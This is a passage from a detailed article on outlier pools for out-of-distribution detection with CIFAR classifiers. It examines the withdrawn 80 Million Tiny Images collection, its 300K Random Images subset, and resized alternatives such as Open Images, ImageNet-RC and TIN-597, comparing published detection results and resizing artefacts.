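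The library pytorch-ood, which collects tools for OOD detection, makes the copies easy to use by providing a loader for the full collection. *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages* links to another copy on archive.org, warns that the creators discourage use of the data, and refers readers to the audit for the reasons. The loader skips the CIFAR images and gives every other image the same placeholder label, so a researcher who uses it for outlier exposure never sees the nouns. Users must download the full collection themselves, but the library automatically downloads 300K Random Images, described there as a cleaned version.

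The 2024 paper *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* reproduces a warning from the Tiny Images entry on Papers with Code, a site that indexed research papers and datasets, that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used". Such warnings are useful, but someone who starts from an old paper's code may never see them.

### How often researchers use withdrawn data

The best counts of use after withdrawal come from other datasets. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed 946 papers that cite three collections of pictures of people, or datasets and models derived from them. Two of the collections, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had gone offline in 2019. In a 20% sample of papers, Peng and colleagues found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in 2020, including uses of their derivatives. Multiplying by five gives roughly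 270 and 365 uses in the year after withdrawal. Peng and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative.

Tiny Images was not one of the cases Peng and colleagues studied, although Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), lists it as one. Their third case was Labeled Faces in the Wild, which its creators never withdrew. Their numbers do not apply directly to Tiny Images, because they attribute part of the continued use to unclear withdrawals. Microsoft said only that the research challenge behind MS-Celeb-1M was over, whereas the creators of Tiny Images gave their reasons and told people to stop using it. Peng and colleagues also attribute the continued use to copies available elsewhere and to derivatives, including networks that others had already trained, and this part of their explanation does apply to Tiny Images. They found 21 repositories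 on the code-sharing site GitHub with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

Luccioni and colleagues included Tiny Images among six withdrawn or partly withdrawn datasets. It was the only one whose creators publicly asked people not to use it, but the researchers report that it was still widely circulated and used in both industry and universities. They give examples but no count, so it is hard to say how much effect the request had.

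*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) searched GitHub for the names of seven withdrawn datasets, including Tiny Images, and found no machine learning system that used any of them. This is weak evidence that the datasets were no longer being used. Peng and colleagues had already found the MS-Celeb-1M models on GitHub, which also hosts the original outlier exposure code, written for Tiny Images. A search by dataset name can easily miss a project that mentions its training data only inside a file.

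Luccioni and colleagues propose a public report for each withdrawal, permanent identifiers for datasets, a central register, and checks by journals and conferences before publication. For outlier exposure, the checks would probably matter most, since a main reason to keep the old pool is to compare results with published papers. If reviewers stopped expecting results on it, authors would have less reason to look for a copy. Deleting the data completely would also create a problem, because later researchers may need to examine what existing systems learned from. Peng and colleagues point to this tension between withdrawing data and archiving it.

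### The position of CIFAR

A CIFAR classifier trained with Open Images as outliers still depends on the withdrawn collection, because its in-distribution images came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Krizhevsky continues to distribute both CIFAR datasets. Luccioni and colleagues list them as related datasets that remain active, and criticise the lack of any systematic review of such datasets after a withdrawal. The creators' request refers to the dataset and copies of it, so people could disagree about whether it applies to subsets.

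The objection to the labels hardly applies to CIFAR, since Krizhevsky's students checked each picture against a short list of harmless classes, but the objection about consent does apply. CIFAR-100 has 3,000 images in five classes of people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman). *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), a proposal for retiring test sets, would let government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups act when a dataset's makers do not. One of its options is a partial update that keeps the sound parts of a dataset. For CIFAR-100, such an update could drop the five classes of people, but a classifier with 95 classes would no longer be directly comparable with the published ones.

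## What is the 300K Random Images subset, and how good a substitute is it?

300K Random Images is a set of 300,000 thumbnails from 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019), who created outlier exposure, made the subset and offer it on their code's web page for anyone who does not want to use the full collection. They describe it there in two sentences, as cleaned and "debiased" (their quotation marks). They removed images of classes in CIFAR, Places and LSUN (the last two are collections of scene photographs), and images with "divisive metadata".

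The loader in pytorch-ood reads the 300K Random Images file as a single array of pixel values. At 3,072 bytes per image, the array takes up about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with about 244 for the pixels of the full collection. The file contains no nouns, search engine names or web addresses, so people who download it cannot look up which search produced a picture. They would have to match the picture's pixels against a copy of the full collection.

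### What the three filters should change

The 2018 filter removed only the exact pictures in CIFAR, so the outliers used to train a CIFAR-10 classifier still included other pictures of cats and trucks. The first of the new filters should remove those too.

Lei, Ji and Liu (2024), in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured how pictures of known classes in the outlier pool affect outlier exposure. They trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10, using pools of 50,000 images that mixed CIFAR-100 with pictures from the other half of CIFAR-10. With the largest logit as the score and ID images as the positives, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 18.0% with a clean pool, 22.1% when 5% of the pool showed known classes, 25.5% at 10%, and 37.7% at 30%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.2% with the clean pool to 89.0% at 30%. By the formula for the ideal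 classifier, with λ = 0.5, a 5% share would lower the confidence on ID images by only about 2%, so the effect seems to be larger in real networks than in the ideal one.

Outlier exposure can still help when the auxiliary images are heavily contaminated, though the benefit shrinks. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, studied classifiers that learn from the unsorted images they meet in use, and simulated those images by mixing CIFAR-100 pictures into 300K Random Images. The FPR95 of outlier exposure, averaged over five test sets, was 45.0% with the subset alone, 53.1% when half of the mixture was CIFAR-100, and 73.6% when nine tenths was, compared with 79.9% for a plain classifier.

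The share of images in the unfiltered collection that belong to CIFAR classes is unknown. WordNet has hundreds of nouns for kinds of bird and dog, so a few percent would not be surprising for CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. Based on Lei and colleagues' figures, removing a few percent of the collection as CIFAR-class images would lower FPR95 by a few points.

A different experiment also suggests that it matters whether the extra images show known classes. In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) added images with random labels to the CIFAR-10 training data. Over many images, random labels push a network toward giving every class equal probability, as outlier exposure does. The harm to accuracy faded as more images from 300K Random Images were added, whereas synthetic pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes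 reduced accuracy at every set size.

Removing whole classes still leaves features that known and unknown objects share. Lei and colleagues give the example of car headlights that look like cats' eyes. They changed the training target so that the network could still respond mildly to such features, which lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 46.2% to 43.0%. The filtering is also specific to CIFAR. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) used the subset as the outlier pool for four ID datasets, including a 32×32 version of ImageNet-1K. The filtering does not remove the hundreds of ImageNet classes that CIFAR lacks, many of which must appear in the subset.

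*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (2022) reports that the first filter covers both CIFAR sets. If so, it also removes CIFAR-100 classes from the outliers used to train a CIFAR-10 classifier, and CIFAR-100 is the usual near-OOD test for CIFAR-10. The 2018 pool could contain pictures of those classes, such as beavers and maple trees, as long as they were not the exact pictures in CIFAR-100. Removing the classes makes the test a better simulation of unfamiliar outliers, but it also removes some of the outliers closest to the CIFAR-10 classes, which may be the most useful ones.

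The second filter does the same for scenes. Places365 and LSUN were two of the eight test sets in 2018, and the pool included search results for words such as "kitchen" and "forest". Rejecting a test kitchen is weaker evidence that a classifier can detect unfamiliar images if it was trained on thousands of kitchens as outliers. The filter should therefore make scores on these two sets somewhat worse but more trustworthy. It probably also removes many pictures like those in iSUN, another scene dataset that later papers often use for testing. It does not target textures or house numbers.

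The third filter should have no measurable effect on detection, because slurs account for so few of the images. Its purpose is ethical.

### Whether the smaller size matters

The subset is about 0.38% of the original collection, but it still has six times as many images as the 50,000 that had been enough in 2018. If the selection was random, as its name suggests, the subset has about four images for each of the roughly 75,000 nouns, minus the filtered ones, so most of the variety should survive.

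The 2018 result, however, came from ten epochs of fine-tuning, which often used about 800,000 outliers in total. At that rate, a network would see each image in the subset fewer than three times. Many later methods train for 100 epochs and draw as many outliers as ID images in each. For CIFAR, that is five million draws, or about 17 per image in the subset, whereas with the full collection a network would hardly ever see the same outlier twice. Memorising an image as an outlier teaches the network little about other outliers. Wei and colleagues warn that a network can easily memorise a finite pool even when its labels are random, and they draw new labels in every epoch to prevent this.

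### What is undocumented

Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain how they identified images of CIFAR classes. If they relied on the nouns, which are unreliable labels, they must have missed many of these images. If they used a trained classifier, they would also have discarded images that only resemble a CIFAR class, including some of the hardest outliers. Checking by hand would be the most reliable method, but they do not mention it.

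"Divisive metadata" is equally vague. The Tiny Images metadata include the noun used as the search term for each image, so the phrase probably refers to slurs and other offensive nouns, but there is no list of the excluded words. The description also leaves out how they drew the 300,000 images and whether anyone looked at them afterwards.

Outsiders could settle some of this in an afternoon at most by classifying 1,000 random images from the file by eye. That would give the share that shows CIFAR classes to within about three percentage points. Thumbnails are sometimes hard to read, but the result would still be better than the present guesswork. Redoing the filtering from the original nouns, however, would require the withdrawn collection.

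### How it became the default for CIFAR

Wei and colleagues used the subset in 2021, mainly to study training with wrong labels. They found that adding outliers with constantly changing random labels keeps a network from memorising its own mislabelled images. The method also improved OOD detection. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, FPR95 was 92.0% for a plain classifier, 24.9% with outlier exposure and 13.4% with their method.

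They described the subset as "a cleaned and debiased dataset with 300K natural images". *OpenMix* (2023), which uses outliers to help a classifier detect its own mistakes, has the same description word for word. Both papers omit the quotation marks that Hendrycks and colleagues had put around "debiased". Both also state that removing the CIFAR classes makes the pool and the ID data disjoint, but nobody can know this because the filter's method and error rate are unpublished.

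The word "debiased" has since acquired two meanings. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* calls the subset "Debiased 300K Tiny Images" and lists the class filters but not the metadata filter, so there the word means that the test is fair. Tamang and colleagues use it in an ethical sense, choosing the "de-biased subset" because of the offensive content in the full collection.

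Katz-Samuels and colleagues described the subset in 2022 only as publicly available. Lei and colleagues then cited them as a precedent when explaining that 80 Million Tiny Images had been withdrawn on ethical grounds and that they were using the cleaned subset instead. Convenience must also have encouraged its use. PyTorch-OOD's worked example of the method, *Outlier Exposure*, trains a CIFAR-10 classifier with the subset, so a student who learns from that example uses it by default.

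### Is a filtered copy acceptable?

The subset has the advantage of coming close to what Prabhu and Birhane had asked for, which was to delete the offensive categories. The file also has no web addresses that lead back to the people in the pictures.

The creators, however, asked people to delete every copy because even manual inspection could not guarantee a clean collection, and a filter on metadata can guarantee even less. Two possible defences of the subset apply equally to the unfiltered collection, so they hardly justify the subset in particular. The first is that the creators' standard would rule out almost any large collection from the web. The second is that a pool for outlier exposure only has to be decent, since nobody looks at it and the network learns from it only to make uncertain predictions.

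Filtering also does not solve the problem of consent. If people are as common in the subset as in the full collection, about 69,000 of its images show them. The subset's legal position is also unclear. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that 80 Million Tiny Images has no licence, whereas the photographs in Open Images have a Creative Commons licence.

A researcher who rejects 300K Random Images but trains on CIFAR-10 needs a reason to treat the two differently. The strongest reason seems to be that people checked every picture in CIFAR-10. Researchers could remove that difference by inspecting the subset and publishing what they found.

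The way people distribute the subset also weakens the ethical case for it. Hendrycks and colleagues present it as an option for those who prefer it, on the same page as links to the full collection and a mirror. In pytorch-ood, the loader for the subset lacks the warning that comes with the full collection. Researchers can therefore use the subset without learning that there is an ethical decision to make.

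### How well it works

None of these papers compares the subset with the full collection under the same conditions, so we don't know how much the switch worsens detection. The subset does work well as an outlier pool for CIFAR-10. Lei and colleagues report that outlier exposure with it cut average FPR95 across six test sets from 56.3% to 4.3%, while accuracy stayed at about 94%.

On CIFAR-100, they report that FPR95 fell from 80.8% to 46.5%. Katz-Samuels and colleagues got 45.0% with half of the training images and five test sets, and Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DOS*, got 47.1% with a different network. Such close agreement is unusual in this field and suggests that a CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to this pool accepts nearly half of the usual test outliers. The 38.5% from 2018 is not comparable because it used a different definition of FPR95 and different test sets.

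Ordinary outlier exposure lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by about one percentage point in these papers. The effect of energy-based fine-tuning was less predictable. Accuracy fell from 74.7% to 62.1% in Lei and colleagues' experiments and from 75.6% to 68.7% in Jiang and colleagues', but only from 76.0% to 74.9% in Katz-Samuels and colleagues'. When a paper uses this pool and reports only detection scores, readers may miss a large drop in accuracy.

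### The same methods with a different pool

Jiang and colleagues wanted to show that outliers should be diverse as well as difficult. At each training step, their method, DOS, groups candidate outliers into clusters of similar images and trains on the image in each cluster that is hardest for the network to recognise as an outlier. They compared DOS with earlier methods on CIFAR-100, using two outlier pools, 300K Random Images and ImageNet-RC, a much larger, down-sampled version of ImageNet. They kept everything else the same, including the network (DenseNet-101), the 100 epochs of training and the six test sets. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent, with ID images as the positives. A plain classifier with MSP scored 83.0%.

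| Method | How it chooses outliers | 300K Random Images | ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | At random | 47.1 | 10.0 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | At random | 37.7 | 9.4 |
| Extra outlier class | At random | 39.9 | 7.6 |
| NTOM | Hardest first | 50.2 | 8.0 |
| POEM | By estimated closeness to the ID data | 55.7 | 6.9 |
| DOS | Hardest in each cluster | 24.4 | 3.2 |

The choice of pool matters more here than the choice of method. Ordinary outlier exposure with ImageNet-RC beats DOS with the subset by 14 points. POEM is the best of the earlier methods with ImageNet-RC but the worst with the subset. Its classification accuracy also drops from 72.4% with ImageNet-RC to 63.4% with the subset.

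Jiang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the subset's small size. This is plausible for NTOM and POEM, which both depend on finding good outliers in the pool, but less convincing for ordinary outlier exposure, which doesn't search for them. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on ten ImageNet classes and used the other 990 as the outlier pool. Outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 26.1% with a quarter of that pool, roughly 300,000 images, and 23.8% with all of it. NTOM depended more on size, with an FPR95 of 66.2% on the quarter and 52.6% on the full pool. Even allowing for the different images and network, outlier exposure's loss of about two points here makes it hard to attribute the 37-point gap between the other two pools to size.

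The scene filter may explain part of the gap, because four of the six test sets consist of scenes and ImageNet-RC had no such filter. But outlier exposure also did much better with ImageNet-RC on textures (8.8% against 57.0%) and house numbers (19.7% against 42.6%), which the filter does not target.

Image format is another possible explanation. A classifier trained by outlier exposure with ImageNet-RC accepted 0.0% of the images in both iSUN and a resized version of LSUN, but 30.9% of those in Places365. Perfect detection of the varied photographs in the first two sets is suspicious given the Places365 result. The classifier may be using the resizing shortcut that Bitterwolf and colleagues described, in which it rejects any test image with traces like those in ImageNet-RC, whatever the image shows.

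The subset doesn't seem to let a network recognize outliers by their format alone. When Katz-Samuels and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with the subset and then used images from it as the test outliers, the classifier accepted 44.3% of them. A network that could tell the pool from CIFAR by its format would have accepted almost none. Some of ImageNet-RC's lead may therefore come from test sets that its format makes easy. If so, the subset is a better pool than the table suggests.

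## Which other collections have been shrunk to serve as pools for small images?

CIFAR classifiers take 32×32 images, but large photograph collections rarely come in that size, so researchers who wanted to replace Tiny Images shrank or cropped larger pictures. The main results are resized Open Images, ImageNet-RC and TIN-597. TIN-597 excludes two fifths of ImageNet's classes to keep the pool clean, whereas nobody seems to have filtered the other two by class. In all three, the shrinking can leave traces that identify the outliers, a weakness that Tiny Images doesn't have as a pool for CIFAR.

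### Open Images at 32×32

Bitterwolf and colleagues resized the 8,945,291 training photographs of Open Images version 4 to 32×32 pixels. They wanted a large pool of mainly natural images on many subjects, as Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended. They drew two pool images for every CIFAR image over 100 epochs, or ten million draws in total. Training therefore used each photograph about once, which gave the network little chance to memorise it.

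The CC BY 2.0 licence lets anyone copy and alter the photographs, even commercially, as long as they credit the photographer. Bitterwolf and colleagues also judged that the collection contains no ethically problematic images, which is hard to reconcile with the photographs of children that Prabhu and Birhane found in it.

They describe no filter for CIFAR classes, and nine million web photographs must include many cats, cars and ships. People are a particular problem for CIFAR-100 because five of its classes are of people. Bitterwolf and colleagues dropped CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, as a test for CIFAR-100 because CIFAR-100 has classes for man and woman, and the same argument applies to people in the pool. Accuracy was 77.2% both with and without exposure, so the overlap did no visible damage to it. This is reassuring only if the network wasn't using differences in file processing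 to tell the pool's people from CIFAR's.

### ImageNet-RC

Chen and colleagues built ImageNet-RC for *ATOM* (2020) from an existing 64×64-pixel copy of ImageNet-1K, which has 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes. During training, their program adds a four-pixel border to each image, takes a random 32×32 crop and randomly flips it left to right. "RC" presumably stands for "random crop".

With the border, the image is 72 pixels wide, so the window has 41 possible positions in each direction, or 1,681 in all. Each window covers at most a quarter of the picture, so ImageNet-RC consists of fragments. When Chen and colleagues applied the same procedure to Tiny Images, it shifted each thumbnail by at most four pixels, so most of those pictures stayed nearly whole.

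Whether images are cropped or shrunk can greatly affect a detector's results. Jiang and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 classifiers on LSUN scene photographs that were either cropped or shrunk to 32×32. DICE, a score that needs no outlier pool, wrongly accepted 0.9% of the cropped images as in-distribution, compared with 49.4% of the shrunken ones.

Chen and colleagues kept the ImageNet classes that overlap with CIFAR, arguing that a random crop is very unlikely to contain the object. They report no measurement of this, and the argument seems optimistic, since a dog that fills half of a photograph will leave fur, a leg or a head in many of the crops. Lei and colleagues found that contamination can be harmful.

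Chen and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-RC contains far fewer near-duplicates of the ID data than Tiny Images does, and they have some indirect evidence. In each epoch, ATOM ranks 400,000 candidate outliers by how ID-like the network scores them, skips a fraction q from the top, and trains on the next 100,000. Skipping the top helps if it is full of images that belong to the known classes. With Tiny Images, validation favoured a q of 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100, which means skipping 50,000 and 200,000 candidates. With ImageNet-RC, skipping none worked best. But that would also happen if the network could recognise ImageNet-RC images by their format, because images of known classes in the pool would then do little harm.

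ImageNet is free for non-commercial use only, so ImageNet-RC suits academic work better than products.

### TIN-597, step by step

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) made TIN-597 as the CIFAR pool for *OpenOOD v1.5*, their benchmark of fixed data and code for comparing OOD detectors. Li and colleagues used the same pool in their CIFAR-10 experiment.

To build the pool, Zhang and colleagues started with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Two hundred of these make up Tiny ImageNet (TIN), a reduced version of ImageNet unrelated to 80 Million Tiny Images. The benchmark uses Tiny ImageNet as a near-OOD test for CIFAR, and its rules don't allow the pool and the test outliers to share categories. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded those 200 classes, leaving 800.

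They then used WordNet to find classes related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Every ImageNet class is a WordNet entry, and WordNet links each entry to broader ones, so a search upwards from "Siamese cat" reaches "cat". They removed 203 related classes and kept 597. ImageNet-1K has about 1,281 training images per class, so TIN-597 would have roughly 765,000 images if it included every image from the remaining classes.

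The filter also gives a rough idea of how much CIFAR-related material ImageNet-RC leaves in. Those 203 classes account for about a fifth of its source images, not counting any CIFAR-related classes among the 200 in Tiny ImageNet. Some related classes aren't the same as any CIFAR class, so the share of images that belong to CIFAR classes must be smaller.

A filter based on WordNet can remove every breed of dog and still leave dogs in the pool, because WordNet organises words rather than pictures. It files "dogsled" under vehicles, for example, although a photograph of a dogsled usually shows dogs. Even so, this pool is the most carefully filtered of the three, and anyone can check its list of classes, which is impossible with 300K Random Images.

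TIN-597 is also convenient because OpenOOD provides a script that downloads its training data, except for the ImageNet-1K training images, which users must get from the official site. Researchers who use the script start from the same files, whereas two groups that shrink Open Images separately may end up with different pools.

### How resizing can give the pool away

Software can shrink a photograph from 500 pixels across to 32 using any of several interpolation methods, which differ in how they compute each new pixel from the old ones. Suppose a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is reduced to half its width. The nearest-neighbour method keeps every second pixel, which leaves solid black or solid white, while averaging each pair of pixels gives an even grey. Photographs are full of fine detail, so the choice of method slightly changes how neighbouring pixels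 relate throughout the image. People hardly notice the difference, but the first layers of an image network respond to such local patterns.

Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that a model can take a shortcut when the interpolation differs between the in-distribution (ID) images and the pool. A separate ID-or-outlier output then reaches 100% accuracy on the training data, and the outlier exposure loss on the pool drops almost to its minimum. They report this from experience and publish no measurements of it.

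The formula for the ideal classifier shows why none of this carries over to other outliers. Suppose every pool image has a trace that no CIFAR-10 image has. A picture of a beaver with CIFAR's processing then appears in neither the pool nor the ID data, so training sets no target for it. Even if the pool contains a thousand beavers, the network can minimize the loss on them by detecting the trace, without learning anything about beavers.

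Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an extreme case of separation that is too easy by training a network to tell CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. The loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs. The network's AUROC was 100% on noise but averaged 45.9% on seven other kinds of outlier, slightly worse than guessing.

Tiny Images and its 300K subset have no resizing mismatch with CIFAR because the same software shrank all of these images. Any other collection was shrunk by a different process, and nobody can shrink CIFAR again to match because Tiny Images, its source, kept only the 32×32 versions.

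The advantage disappears with other ID data. Tamang and colleagues used the 300K subset with a 32×32 version of ImageNet-1K, whose images had been processed differently from those in the subset.

### Signs of the problem in published results

Bitterwolf and colleagues thought that Open Images met their requirements, including having no obvious cues that mark its images as outliers, but their own figures leave room for doubt. The table compares two CIFAR-100 networks, each trained with a different pool and each with a separate output for telling ID images from outliers. It gives the percentage of outliers that this output accepts at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images. An output that had learned nothing useful would accept about 95%.

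| Test outliers | Trained with Open Images | Trained with Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|
| New Open Images photographs | 0.1 | 66.8 |
| New Tiny Images pictures | 85.1 | 44.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 82.5 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10.8 | 25.2 |

The network trained with Open Images rejects practically every new photograph from that collection but accepts most pictures from Tiny Images, although both collections cover a huge range of subjects. A trace left by image processing would explain this difference, whether it comes from the interpolation, the size of the original files or their compression. It would also explain the perfect score on classroom photographs, which were large and had to be shrunk. Cluttered scenes can't fully explain the difference, since Tiny Images has plenty of those too. The comparison is imperfect because the network trained with Open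 Images also had stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

Ordinary outlier exposure shows a similar pattern. With Open Images as the pool, the CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 77.4% of Tiny Images pictures, the same as without exposure. The CIFAR-10 classifier's acceptance rate fell from 53.4% to 42.3%, so some of what it learned did transfer.

TIN-597 has a related problem, because it comes from ImageNet, as does one of the test sets, Tiny ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, the benchmark's near-OOD score is the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. In Zhang and colleagues' results, exposure raised this score from 80.3% to 88.3%. CIFAR-10 is unlikely to account for much of the rise, since Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier scored 76% on CIFAR-10 after exposure to Open Images. If the CIFAR-10 AUROC is about 80%, the Tiny ImageNet AUROC must be about 97%.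 Such a high score on a supposedly difficult test would suggest that the network has learned to recognise ImageNet pictures, by their traces or style, more than unfamiliar objects in general.

### What researchers do about it

Some remedies change the test sets rather than the pool. Zhang and colleagues leave out the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet that many earlier papers used as test sets, because obvious artefacts in those images make detection trivial. They also make sure that each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data, such as CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10. This is probably the most useful check available, because processing traces do not help a network separate datasets from the same source. It can show that a network relies on those traces, but does not prevent it from doing so.

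Even when ID and outlier images are the same size, a network could separate them by sharpness alone. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024), which uses both ImageNet-RC and TIN-597 with CIFAR, sets the ID images and the TIN-597 images to 64×64. CIFAR images have to be enlarged to reach that size, which adds no detail, while ImageNet photographs have to be reduced and stay sharp.

Another option would be to blur or compress both sets in the same way until the traces disappear, but Ruff and colleagues found that blurring pool images quickly made them less useful. A direct test would be to shrink Open Images with several interpolation methods, train a CIFAR classifier with each version, and compare the results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images, which would take fairly little compute. None of these papers reports such a test, so the size of the effect is unknown.

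### The pools for small images compared

The image count for TIN-597 is the estimate given above. "First use" means the earliest use as an outlier pool among the papers discussed here.

| Pool | Source | Images | Classes | Filters | Resolution | Licence | First use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Image search engines | 79,302,017 | About 75,000 search nouns | Exact CIFAR images | 32×32 | None | 2018 |
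| 300K Random Images | 80 Million Tiny Images | 300,000 | No labels | CIFAR, Places and LSUN classes; "divisive metadata" | 32×32 | None | 2021 |
| Open Images v4, resized | Web photographs | 8,945,291 | Several labels per image, unused | None described | 32×32, from various sizes | CC BY 2.0 | 2021 |
| ImageNet-RC | ImageNet-1K at 64×64 | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | None | 32×32 random crops | Non-commercial use | 2020 |
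| TIN-597 | ImageNet-1K | About 765,000 | 597 | 200 Tiny ImageNet classes; 203 classes related to CIFAR | Resized to suit the classifier, such as 64×64 | Non-commercial use | 2023 |

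## How much do results change when only the pool changes?

The cleanest way to compare two pools is to train the same classifier once with each and test both versions on the same outliers. Jiang and colleagues did this with 300K Random Images and ImageNet-RC, and the average FPR95 of ordinary outlier exposure changed by 37 points. The fullest comparison that includes the original pool, 80 Million Tiny Images, is in a 2022 paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who also trained with Open Images. They were comparing methods rather than pools, so the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, and their published averages cover different test sets.

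### Open Images and Tiny Images on the same tests

For outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, the published mean FPR95 is 15.2% with Open Images as the training pool and 8.3% with Tiny Images, counting in-distribution images as positives. The two means cover different test sets, because each includes a test on images from the other pool but not on new images from its own training pool.

The table includes only the tests that both halves share, and the means are recalculated from those tests. All figures are FPR95 in percent for ordinary outlier exposure.

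| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, Open Images | CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | CIFAR-100, Open Images | CIFAR-100, Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.6 | 2.0 | 47.4 | 34.4 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| Uniform noise | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Smooth noise | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| The other CIFAR set | 54.1 | 26.1 | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.5 | 0.7 | not used | not used |
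| Mean of the shared tests | 10.7 | 5.1 | 26.6 | 28.8 |
| Published mean | 15.2 | 8.3 | 35.0 | 34.9 |

On CIFAR-10, using Tiny Images instead of Open Images halves the average error. Most of the difference comes from the near-OOD test, CIFAR-100. The classifier trained with Open Images accepts 54% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 26% for the one trained with Tiny Images. Plain classifiers accept 60% to 63%, so Open Images removes about a tenth of the errors on this test and Tiny Images removes more than half. Most of the remaining difference comes from house numbers. The two pools give similar results on noise, classrooms and faces.

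On CIFAR-100, Tiny Images loses its advantage on average, and Open Images leads by 2.3 points. This lead depends entirely on the classroom images. The Tiny Images classifier accepts 72 of the 300, and the Open Images classifier accepts none. The difference is too large to be due to chance in the choice of images, but 300 pictures of one kind of room make up a fifth of the average. Without them, Tiny Images leads, with a lower mean of 30.1% against 33.2% for Open Images. The perfect score on classrooms is also one of the results that suggest the network may have learned to detect traces of resizing.

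Neither pool helps much with the hardest test for a CIFAR-100 classifier, which is rejecting CIFAR-10 images. A classifier trained without outlier exposure accepts 81% to 82% of them, compared with 84.6% after exposure to Open Images and 79.8% after exposure to Tiny Images.

### Testing each classifier on the other pool

The same experiments show how well a classifier trained with one large collection as outliers detects images from the other. The table again gives the FPR95 of outlier exposure in percent.

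| Classifier and pool | New Open Images photographs | New Tiny Images pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Open Images | 3.5 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | 27.1 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Open Images | 1.3 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny Images | 65.1 | 45.6 |

Each classifier does best on new images from the pool it was trained with, but training with Tiny Images helps more on Open Images than the reverse. It reduces the CIFAR-10 classifier's acceptance of Open Images photographs from 66.4% to 27.1%, and the CIFAR-100 classifier's from 82.5% to 65.1%. Training with Open Images brings a much smaller improvement on Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and none for CIFAR-100.

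The test on Tiny Images may cover only a narrow range of subjects. Bitterwolf and colleagues took 30,080 consecutive images from the middle of the collection, which averages 1,056 images per noun. If the file is ordered by noun, these images would come from only about 28 nouns.

The cross-tests also explain why the two published means for CIFAR-100 are almost equal. The Open Images classifier does worse on Tiny Images pictures (77.4%) than the Tiny Images classifier does on Open Images photographs (65.1%). Including these results in the means cancels the lead that the Open Images classifier has on the shared tests.

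### What else differed between the two experiments

Training differed in three ways besides the pool. Bitterwolf and colleagues used AutoAugment, a set of strong random changes to colour and shape, only with Open Images. For Tiny Images, they took the plain and exposed classifiers from the weights that Hendrycks and colleagues released, and the energy-based classifier from the group that developed it. The weight λ on the outlier loss was 1 in the new training, while the released outlier exposure networks presumably used the original 0.5.

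AutoAugment seems to matter mainly for artificial noise. On the six shared tests for CIFAR-10, the plain classifier with AutoAugment averages 52.9%, and the older one without it averages 64.3%. Most of that gap comes from uniform noise, where they accept 17.5% and 75.7% respectively. On the other five tests, they average 60.0% and 62.1%. The published results cannot rule out an interaction between stronger augmentation and exposure that plain classifiers would not show.

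The old checkpoints are not the main cause either. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained some other methods themselves with both pools, and one of these, a classifier with an extra outlier class, shows about the same gap as outlier exposure. Scored by the highest probability among the known classes, it accepted 55.2% of CIFAR-100 images when trained with Open Images and 24.1% when trained with Tiny Images.

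The paper includes Open Images classifiers trained with different values of λ. On CIFAR-10, reducing λ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the acceptance of CIFAR-100 images only from 54.1% to 53.1%, and even λ = 0.1 leaves it at 48.4%. λ matters more on CIFAR-100, where λ = 0.5 gives a mean of 28.2% over the five shared tests, practically the same as the 28.8% for Tiny Images. The small lead of Open Images may therefore come from the weight on the loss.

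Results also vary with the random starting point of training. Over five runs with Open Images, the CIFAR-10 classifier accepted an average of 54.4% of CIFAR-100 images, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The 28-point difference between the pools is far too large to be explained by this variation. The CIFAR-100 classifier's results are less stable. Its acceptance of house numbers had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and its acceptance of smooth noise averaged 5.2%, compared with 0.1% in the main results.

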